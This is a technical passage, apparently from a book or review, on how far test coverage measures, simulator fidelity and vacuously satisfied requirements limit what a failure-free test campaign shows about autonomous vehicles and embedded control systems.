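A random sample without a failure gives an upper bound on a system's likely failure rate, but it doesn't show which situations the tests left out. Coverage measures help identify these gaps. Each divides something into items, such as regions of the parameter space, kinds of traffic situation or lines of code, and gives the share that the tests have exercised. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, argue that this figure is useful to a designer whose search has found no failures.

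An item usually counts as covered after a single test. To treat the whole item as safe, the tester must assume that the system behaves the same way throughout it. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) calls this the uniformity hypothesis.

| Measure | What 100 per cent means | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | every cell of the parameter grid contains a test | other points in the same cells |
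| t-way combinations | every combination of values of any t parameters occurs in some test | combinations of more than t parameters |
| Situation coverage | every listed kind of situation occurs in some test | variations within a kind, and unlisted situations |
| Statement coverage | every statement in the program has run | the same statements with other data |
| MC/DC | each condition has changed the result of its decision by itself | whether that change reaches an output |
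| Neuron coverage | each neuron's output has exceeded a threshold at least once | combinations of neurons |

### Covering the parameter space

Dividing each of the ten AT1 parameters into five equal parts gives $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, cells. A campaign of 1,500 simulations fills at most 0.015 per cent of them. Adimoolam and colleagues use a logarithmic measure called cell occupancy,

$$\frac{\log(\text{filled cells})}{\log(\text{all cells})},$$

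which gives 45 per cent for the same campaign. At 90 per cent, four cells in five would still be empty. The logarithm keeps the values in a convenient range for comparing searches on one grid, but anyone who takes 45 per cent for the tested share of the space is wrong by a factor of about 3,000.

Even tests that cover every cell of the grid might miss the AT1 violation. Full throttle breaks the limit by only about 0.2 miles per hour, and the cell containing it includes throttle settings from 80 to 100 and brake settings from 0 to 65, so most tests in that cell would pass.

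Star discrepancy measures how unevenly $N$ tests fill a box whose sides run from 0 to 1. For every smaller box $B$ with one corner at the origin, it compares the share of tests inside $B$ with the volume of $B$, and takes the largest difference:

$$D^* = \sup_B \left| \frac{\text{tests in } B}{N} - \text{volume}(B) \right|.$$

On a single parameter, tests at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 have a discrepancy of 0.125. Tests at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 have a discrepancy of 0.8, because all four lie in the first fifth of the range. A discrepancy of zero would mean a perfectly even spread, which no finite set of tests achieves.

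Dispersion measures the largest unexplored gap. A Lipschitz constant would have to limit how much robustness can change over that distance. However carefully a tester spaces 1,500 tests in ten dimensions, some input will differ from each test in at least one parameter by at least 24 per cent of that parameter's range.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests than a full grid. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and if each parameter has five values, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But a suite of 40 tests covers at most 4,800 of the 15,000 three-way combinations, which leaves over two thirds untested. It covers at most 6.4 per cent of the four-way combinations and 40 of the 9,765,625 combinations of all ten parameters.

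On AT1, the first four throttle settings and the first two brake settings determine what happens in the first 20 seconds. If a violation needs full throttle in all four and no braking in either of the two, only one of the 15,625 six-way combinations triggers it, and the 40 tests include at most 40 of those combinations. The suite would probably miss the violation despite its 100 per cent pairwise coverage. The choice of values also matters, because with throttle settings of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, no test could apply full throttle.

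### Covering situations

Situation coverage measures testing against a list of situations the machine could encounter in its surroundings. Alexander and colleagues describe software that distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three would cover every distinction the software makes but would not reveal that it does not account for snow. A tester who lists weather types independently of the software may think of snow, but the coverage figure will not reflect any situation the tester leaves off the list.

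A planned situation may also fail to occur. If a car brakes early and so another driver never cuts in front of it, passing the test shouldn't count as coverage of cutting in. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta's *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* therefore uses a monitor that checks each run for violations and also checks whether the intended scenario took place.

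In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested whether higher situation coverage reveals more faults. They sorted road maps into 216 cells by three distances, such as the distance from start to destination, and planted seven faults in a simple simulated car. They then gave two test generators the same computing time. The one that discarded maps from filled cells reached about 80 per cent coverage, and the random one reached 36 per cent. Both found all seven faults, but the first averaged 5.05 faults per map and the random one 4.50. In further experiments, coverage explained only 17 per cent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

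This is weak evidence against situation coverage in general. Hawkins and Alexander chose faults that were easy to trigger, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without those faults. They expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults are triggered by rarer combinations of circumstances.

### Covering code and neurons

Statement coverage counts the program statements that have run, and decision coverage counts the outcomes of true-or-false decisions. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which regulators require for the most critical aircraft software, also requires tests in which each condition changes the result of its decision by itself. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, gives a short program that illustrates the measure and its main weakness. The program takes the true-or-false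 inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and makes three decisions. It sets *x* to (*a* and *b* and (not *c* or *d*)), then sets *y* to (*x* or *c*), and outputs (*y* and (*b* or *d*)).

The following seven tests, with 1 for true and 0 for false, reach 100 per cent MC/DC.

| Test | a | b | c | d | x | y | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
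| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in *a*, and *x* changes between them, which is what MC/DC requires for *a*. If the programmer forgot to include *a* in the decision for *x*, test 3 gives *x* the wrong value. But *c* is true, so *y* is true either way, the output stays the same, and all seven tests pass. The fault reaches the output only if *a* and *c* are false and *b* is true. A stricter version, observable MC/DC, requires each condition's effect to reach an output and would have forced a test of that case.

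Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the same multiplications run for nearly every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. *D-Score* (2023) defines it as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images reached neuron coverage of only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent. Yet two inputs could reach 100 per cent if one activated half the neurons and the other activated the rest. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews finer variants, including an adaptation of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

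### Searches that also pursue coverage

Spreading tests out and pursuing low robustness compete for the same simulations. A search that only spreads its tests spends most of them on inputs that pass easily, while one that only pursues low robustness can get stuck in a local minimum. Adimoolam and colleagues built a search that does both. It cuts the parameter space into rectangles, placing each cut so that it separates low from high robustness as well as possible. It then allocates new tests to rectangle $i$ with probability

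$$P_i = w R_i + (1-w) C_i,$$

where $R_i$ is higher for rectangles with low robustness and $C_i$ is higher for those with low cell occupancy. With their setting of $w = 0.5$, a rectangle with $R_i = 0.8$ and $C_i = 0.2$ receives half of the tests. A search guided only by robustness would give it 80 per cent. Each of these tests goes into an empty cell, and if none finds a violation, local searches start from the lowest points.

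On an engine's fuel controller, this method found a violation with all four random seeds in under 3,000 seconds. The local search alone found none in 5,000 seconds, and random tests restricted to empty cells succeeded with two seeds. On an industrial fuel-cell model, the new method and uniform random sampling each succeeded in three of four runs. When the researchers made the cells five times narrower, the new method succeeded only once, because it spent more time close to inputs it had already tried. Each simulation took one to two minutes and each run stopped after 45 minutes. Four such runs per method are too few to rank the methods.

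Adimoolam and colleagues also prove that a search that keeps filling new cells will eventually find a violation, provided that robustness is continuous, the failure region has some thickness and the cells are small enough. The tester doesn't know how small the cells need to be. If the failure region spans a tenth of the range in each of ten parameters, cells half as wide as the region would be small enough, but there would be about ten trillion of them.

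### Fault detection in ordinary code

Gay and colleagues measured how many planted faults high-coverage tests find in seven critical systems: four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 faulty versions of each system by inserting or replacing a single operator or variable. They used a proof tool to generate tests with the highest achievable coverage and compared them with random suites that had the same total number of steps. The table gives the median percentage of faults that showed up in the outputs.

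| System | MC/DC suite | Random, same size | Observable MC/DC suite | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
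| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four avionics systems, the random suites found more faults than the MC/DC suites. Masking, as in the seven-test example, explains much of the difference. On the first cockpit display, the MC/DC suites found 18.6 per cent of the faults when the researchers checked only the outputs, and 88.6 per cent when they also checked every internal variable.

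On the other three systems, random tests left much of the code unexercised and found few faults, so their low coverage correctly indicated that they were missing faults. Coverage was also useful as a supplement to random testing. When the researchers trimmed random suites for vertical flight guidance but kept their MC/DC coverage, the trimmed suites found 81.9 per cent of the faults, compared with 76.6 per cent for random suites of the same size.

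Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied suites with incomplete coverage, which is more common in practice than full coverage. They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and measured the share of planted faults that each suite detected. They compared the suites' rankings by coverage and by faults detected using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always detects more faults and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 across suites of all sizes, but it was always lower among suites with the same number of tests. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, and to about zero for the date library Joda Time. Much of the apparent benefit of coverage therefore came from the number of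 tests. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the variation that coverage could explain. They also show that if a study records only whether each suite detects one particular fault, and 90 per cent of suites do, even a perfectly related score can't correlate with detection above about 0.58. This second objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults that each suite detected.

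Coverage predicts fault detection better in comparisons between projects. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) took one suite from each of many open-source projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite detects. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a similar contrast for tests written by language models. Coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the detection of real bugs across all suites, but moderately to strongly when each model counted as one data point. Coverage may therefore distinguish a neglected program from a well-tested one but not rank two similar suites. Small differences may be especially uninformative when coverage is low, because Chekam and colleagues, as cited in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), found that fault detection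 rose significantly only once coverage was high.

### Fault detection in neural networks

Neuron coverage has a poorer record. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with an estimate of how far an input must change before the network's answer changes. The correlation was weakly negative, between −0.16 and −0.29. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) applied a coverage measure modelled on MC/DC to 200 sets of 1,000 images. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images (correlation −0.54), which are images altered to make the network err. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) rarely found a significant correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

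Tests generated for neuron coverage can still be useful. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a finding that such tests uncover fewer defects than tests that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which its output changes fastest. But retraining on the gradient-based tests didn't repair the defects the coverage-driven tests uncovered. The two methods apparently find different defects, so a team may want both.

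### Autopilots that are inconsistent between tests

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined the uniformity hypothesis for driverless cars in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They argue that testers usually assume an autopilot is consistent in two ways: it is rational, meaning that if it passes a hard test it also passes easier versions, and it is determinate, meaning that if it completes a manoeuvre safely it also does so when the test starts at any point partway through.

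Suppose a car needs three seconds to reach a junction and another car approaches at the speed limit of 14 metres per second. The approaching car must then be at least 42 metres away for the first car to go ahead safely. A rational autopilot that safely goes first at 42 metres will also do so at 60, so one test at 42 metres covers all greater distances. Li and colleagues tried such cases on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four that rely on end-to-end AI. Apollo, a modular system, failed easier cases after passing harder ones in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests. All four AI autopilots did the same in one or two of the four scenario types, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests.

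Determinacy failed more widely. A car that always brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 63 metres to stop from 27.5 metres per second, whether it starts at that speed or has slowed to it from 30. Seven of the eight autopilots lacked this consistency. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30, and the difference for Autoware was 22.1 metres.

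One test of the Carla autopilot shows how this can hide a collision. Starting at 5.0 metres per second, the car crossed a junction safely ahead of another vehicle. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second, and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres from the crossing point. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that state, the car accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided. A coverage measure based on positions and speeds would have counted that state as covered after the first test. The autopilot's behaviour evidently also depended on something else, perhaps its earlier plan.

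Commercial autopilots may be more consistent than these eight, but testers would have to check that before relying on coverage. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate, because a few tests at the critical distances could then cover many easier cases.

### Using coverage to find gaps

A coverage report is most reliable about the items that no test reached. If none of 1,500 simulations made the transmission change down into first gear, the clean result provides no evidence about that gear change. A covered item shows only that at least one test reached it. For this reason, Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program but advise against setting it as a target.

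A team can also check how well one passing test represents the rest of its cell. It might run 20 random tests in each of several cells and compare the robustness values within each cell. If the values vary little, a single pass is reasonable evidence about the rest of that cell. If some tests come close to a violation, the team should divide the cell or start a new search there.

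## Experiments comparing simulated and physical tests

A search can cover its parameter space thoroughly and still be wrong about the physical machine, because every run took place in a simulator. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and in the corresponding physical test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that this gap can cause. One is a false alarm, where a test fails in simulation but passes in reality, and the other is false confidence, where a test passes in simulation but would fail on the real machine.

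Engineers can expose a false alarm by repeating the failed test on the physical machine. When a simulated campaign finds no failures, the concern is instead that some tests that passed would fail on the machine. Engineers can measure how often this happens only by physically running tests that passed in simulation, which few teams have an obvious reason to do.

### A car on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) selected tests that had passed and tests that had failed in simulation, and ran them on a track with a Lincoln MKZ using Baidu's Apollo software. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The three parameters are when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The centre of the car must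 stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, so robustness is the smallest distance between them minus 2.5 metres.

Two per cent of the 1,294 simulated tests violated the requirement. The researchers chose seven to repeat on the track: two that failed in simulation, three that passed but lay close to failures in the parameter space, and two that passed and were surrounded by other passing tests. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian.

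| Verdict in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Track runs with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

The second row is the relevant one for a clean result. One failure in 15 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation assumes that the 15 runs are independent, which is generous because they are repeated runs of five tests.

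The failure occurred in a test where the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian. On the track, the distances in three runs were 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 metres. In the first run, the software alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. A team that ran this test only once would probably have seen it pass. One of the two tests chosen as robustly safe had a margin of 2.95 metres in simulation, but came within 0.29 metres of a violation in one run on the track.

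Some of the difference came from how the team staged the tests. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again using the recorded timings. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

### Motion errors and perception errors

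Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small indoor vehicle to find out which parts of a simulation cause wrong verdicts. They compared four set-ups:

- Software-in-the-loop testing simulates the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the real vehicle's motion but feeds the driving software simulated sensor data.
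- Mixed reality uses the real vehicle and real sensor data, with virtual obstacles inserted into the data.
- Real-world testing simulates nothing.

They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands, and the other locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended with the vehicle colliding or leaving its lane.

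| Driving system and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
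| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced both false alarms and missed failures. It gave five false alarms for the camera system on the hard course. In the other five rows, 24 simulated runs had no failure, but the vehicle failed in seven of the corresponding real runs.

The simulated motion had large errors. On left turns, for example, the simulated vehicle's turning radius was 45 per cent too small. Using the real vehicle's motion removed nearly all of these errors but did not correct the verdicts on the hard course, where the camera system still failed all five runs and the depth-sensor system failed only two of eight.

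Perception mattered more. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs on the hard course, and the difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Its real-world failures had therefore come from errors in detecting obstacles, a task that the idealised simulated sensor made too easy.

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but three to eight runs per row can't establish that it always will. The small vehicle, simple courses and less than fully photorealistic simulator images may have exaggerated the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators. They suggest using mixed reality to replay critical cases from simulation. After a campaign that finds no failures, the critical cases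 would be the tests that passed with the lowest robustness.

### When simulators disagree

Testing in a second simulator costs less than testing on a track and can show that a verdict depends on which simulator was used. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The same scenarios produced notably different safety violations in the two simulators, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently.

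*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends repeating failed tests in a second simulator, because some failures occur in only one simulator. This removes false alarms but doesn't help with a campaign that found no failures. To check whether the first simulator missed any, a tester would have to repeat passing tests.

Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than agreement with a physical test. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two simulators together predicted the failures of a small vehicle's digital twin better than either did alone, but the digital twin is itself a simulation. Simulators can share errors. If two of them made obstacles equally easy to detect, the depth-sensor system would have passed the hard course in both.

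### When one simulator disagrees with itself

The transmission model in the worked example is deterministic, but many driving simulations aren't. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo and found that many failures weren't fully reproducible from identical inputs, mainly because Apollo itself is non-deterministic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrent processes as further causes. A test whose verdict changes between identical runs is called flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

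Flakiness is separate from the reality gap, but it also weakens a clean result. If an input causes a violation in 20 per cent of its simulations, a campaign that runs it once will miss the violation 80 per cent of the time. Fourteen runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. Repeating every input 14 times would use up most simulation budgets, but repeating only the ten inputs with the lowest robustness would add 130 simulations.

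### A margin larger than the simulator's error

If the simulator's error has a known limit, a large enough robustness margin guarantees that the real system also passes. Suppose that each real signal differs from its simulated counterpart by at most $e$ at every moment. Let $K$ be the most that the margin of any comparison in the formula can change per unit of signal error. Then

$$\rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}_{\text{real}}) \ge \rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}_{\text{sim}}) - K e,$$

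so the real run satisfies the requirement whenever the simulated robustness is above $Ke$. The reason is that robustness combines the comparisons only by reversing signs and taking minima and maxima. If no comparison changes by more than $Ke$, none of these operations can produce a larger change.

In AT1, the only comparison is 120 minus the speed, so $K = 1$. The near miss had a robustness of +0.42, so the real car also stays below 120 miles per hour in that test if the simulated speed is always within 0.4 miles per hour of the real one. If the error could be as large as 0.5, the real car might not stay below 120. For a requirement on the gap between two cars, $K = 2$, because the simulator may place one car too far forward and the other too far back.

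The limit has to apply to the complete closed loop, because a small sensor error can make the software brake instead of accelerate, after which the real and simulated cars keep moving further apart. Small delays also produce large values of $e$. If a real car travels at 14 metres per second and does everything half a second later than the simulated one, the two are 7 metres apart throughout.

The Skorokhod metric deals with delays by allowing small shifts in time. It measures the largest remaining deviation in either time or value, so two otherwise identical paths are a distance of 1 apart if one lags by a second or is a metre off at a single point. The simulated run then needs a margin in time as well as in value. If the real car might be a second behind or ahead, AT1 has to hold for 21 simulated seconds to guarantee that it holds for 20 real ones. The near miss exceeds 120 soon after 20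 seconds, so it might not meet this longer requirement.

Fremont and colleagues calculated this distance for the four track runs with accurate position data. The average distance between the real path and its five repeated simulations ranged from 5.05 to 10.88, in metres or seconds. The largest simulated margin among their safe tests was only 3.45 metres. They concluded that their simulator wasn't yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

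### Estimating the error from paired runs

To estimate the simulation's error, a team runs the same tests in simulation and on the machine. If the campaign found no violation, the only errors that matter are those where the simulation overstates robustness, so the team can subtract the real robustness from the simulated robustness in each test and take the largest difference. This measures the error's effect on the requirement directly, so the team doesn't need $K$.

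The track experiment provides 23 such pairs. In 17 of them, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one, so the simulator usually overstated the danger. But in the run with the largest error in the other direction, the real car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, 3.91 metres closer than simulated. If the allowance for error is 3.91 metres, none of the five safe tests had a large enough simulated margin.

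The largest shortfall so far is not a limit on all future shortfalls. If the paired tests and the next test are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their results is equally likely, the next shortfall exceeds the largest of $n$ earlier ones with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This again applies conformal prediction, but to the simulator's errors instead of a surrogate model's. With 23 exchangeable pairs, the probability would be about 4 per cent. But the track runs were repeats of seven tests the researchers had deliberately chosen, so even this figure doesn't strictly apply.

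A guarantee for one further test is also much weaker than a guarantee for a campaign. At 4 per cent each, about 60 of 1,500 tests could exceed the allowance. With $n$ paired runs, the probability that at least one test exceeds it is at most $1{,}500/(n+1{,}500)$, and lowering this bound to 5 per cent takes 28,500 paired runs. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for a day to set up their equipment and complete about 25 runs. At that pace, 28,500 runs would take more than three years of daily testing, whereas physically running all 1,500 tests would take 60 days.

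A random sample of the passing tests is more practical. Physically running 60 of them would take less than three days at the same pace. If none fails, the rule of three limits the probability that a randomly chosen passing test fails on the machine to 5 per cent. A team that picks only convenient or comfortably safe tests will probably underestimate false confidence.

### Conditions without paired runs

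Estimates from paired runs apply only to conditions like those of the runs. In the track experiment, violations also occurred in simulation when the pedestrian started late, but those tests were hard to reproduce with the track equipment. The site also limits speeds to under 30 miles per hour, so the pairs provide no direct evidence about the simulator's accuracy on a fast road.

An estimate of how closely simulation matches reality in one setting can be badly wrong in another, as tests of the small indoor vehicle show. With the camera system on the easy course, the simulated and real paths differed by 0.53 metres, and neither vehicle failed. In the unfamiliar room, the paths differed by 3.73 metres, and the real vehicle failed every run while the simulated one failed none. The researchers attribute this to the new visual surroundings, which disturbed the network in the real room but were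 not reproduced well enough in simulation to have the same effect.

Learned driving systems can react abruptly to such changes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned models on pairs of simulated routes with the same location and traffic, where one route contained an unfamiliar element such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rate fell by 22.8 per cent on average. When the road was blocked by a wall, usually one with a picture of a road printed on it, the models they examined most closely dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero. Both routes in each pair were simulated, so these results don't measure the reality gap, but they give a reason to doubt that an error measured in familiar scenes will stay the same in unfamiliar ones.

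### What researchers and companies measure

Published studies rarely report the numbers needed to judge a campaign that found no failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving tests, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 propose ways to reduce the gap and 132 directly compare matched simulated and real data. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass rates or how often a driver had to take over. The most common measurements, in 107 studies, concern sensor data and object detection.

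A better score on those measurements doesn't necessarily make test verdicts more accurate. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can reverse the verdict on a test where the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) call for public sets of paired runs that report false alarms and false confidence separately. Of the 235 studies, 188 release no data, code or other material. Under guidance on simulator credibility, developers are already asked for virtual–physical comparisons, but according to the review, researchers still have to work out which comparisons are enough for a particular claim.

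Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. None reported a generally effective way to decide when the evidence is sufficient. The experts said that how accurate a simulator must be depends on its purpose, since one that is adequate for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. One expert added that neural networks may behave differently after developers convert and compress them to run on a vehicle's computer. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers or their industry partners, so other companies may work differently.

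### How much detail the failure records contain

Once physical tests produce failures, the conclusions also depend on how precisely the team recorded those failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call this level of detail "data fidelity", which is different from the realism of a simulator. For the safety monitor described earlier, separating false alarms from missed hazards affects the conclusions only after the first failure.

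Suppose the monitor makes about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error, and assumes that neither type can be rarer than a tiny minimum rate, needs about $10^{13}$ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who only counts failures would need about a thousandth as many. Both use conservative Bayesian inference, but the method is conservative only for the data the assessor gives it, so leaving out the type of error can make the result far too optimistic.

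If the records don't show whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest value. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed hazards or one of each.

Road records can also depend on simulation. If the monitor makes a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. To decide whether the intervention was a false alarm, analysts have to simulate that outcome with a model of the car and the surrounding traffic. An error in the model can lead them to mislabel a real event, and the monitor calculations don't account for this possibility.

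## Studies of specifications: empty passes and missing requirements

Even with a perfect simulator, a campaign can find no violations because of how engineers wrote the requirement. The condition of an "if–then" requirement may never be met during the tests, or the requirement may leave out the behaviour that matters.

### Passing without a test

The competition's fuel-control requirement AFC27 says roughly that if the throttle rises or falls sharply, the engine's fuel ratio settles within a second. Khandait and colleagues give the formula as

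$$G_{[11,50]}\big((\text{rise} \lor \text{fall}) \rightarrow G_{[1,5]}(|\mu| < 0.008)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the relative error in the ratio of air to fuel. A rise means that the throttle is below 8.8 degrees and exceeds 40 degrees at some moment in the next 0.05 seconds. A fall is the same change in reverse. From one to five seconds after either, the error must stay below 0.8 per cent.

A run satisfies a conditional requirement vacuously if the condition never comes true. For example, if a requirement applies only when the throttle rises or falls, a run that holds the throttle at 30 degrees passes however badly the controller mixes the fuel.

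A poor choice of input signals can make every run vacuous. In the competition, the throttle is constant over ten five-second segments and can jump between them. If a tester instead joined control points five seconds apart with straight lines, the throttle could change by at most 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds, so no input would contain a sharp change. A campaign of any length would then find no violation, even if the fuel controller didn't work at all.

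### How the score hides an unmet condition

As in the engine-speed example of the scale problem, the robustness of "if A, then B" is the larger of two margins:

$$\rho(A \rightarrow B) = \max\big(-\rho(A),\ \rho(B)\big).$$

The first term is the margin by which the run misses the condition, and the second is the margin by which it satisfies the consequence. The score doesn't show which term it came from. The table compares three invented runs of AFC27 at the moment that determines each run's robustness.

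| Throttle | Largest fuel error | Margin by which the condition is false | Margin of the consequence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady at 30 | 0.020 | 21.2 | −0.012 | 21.2 |
| drops from 50 to 5 | 0.005 | −3.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| drops from 50 to 8.803 | 0.020 | 0.003 | −0.012 | 0.003 |

Only the drop to 5 degrees tests the controller. The drop to 8.803 degrees misses the definition of a fall by 0.003 degrees, so its fuel error, which is two and a half times the limit, doesn't count. Both drops score 0.003. The steady run has the same large error and gets by far the highest score.

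Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, show an empty pass on a public engine model. Their requirement keeps the air-to-fuel ratio within 1 per cent of 14.7 for two seconds after the accelerator pedal jumps by more than 10 degrees. In one run, the pedal moved in steps of 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applied. The robustness was still 0.08, the distance between the highest ratio and its limit, and an engineer would probably take this for a narrow pass.

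They therefore split the score into two numbers. Output robustness treats every comparison on an input signal as infinitely far from changing, so a vacuous pass scores infinity. Input vacuity measures how far the input is from meeting the condition, and in this run that distance was 0.05 degrees.

The choice of score also affects the search. When Ferrère and colleagues expressed the pedal angle in revolutions instead of degrees, the ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 simulations and the search found no violation. A search guided by output robustness found a violation after 88 simulations. On an industrial fuel-cell model, the search found no violation with either score.

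### Detecting vacuous passes

Engineers who verify computer chips have long dealt with this problem in model checking, where a program proves that a finite model meets its specification. Beer and colleagues found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They also reported, in a passage Ball and Kupferman quote in *Vacuity in Testing*, that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. "Always" may be too strong, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, refers to studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem.

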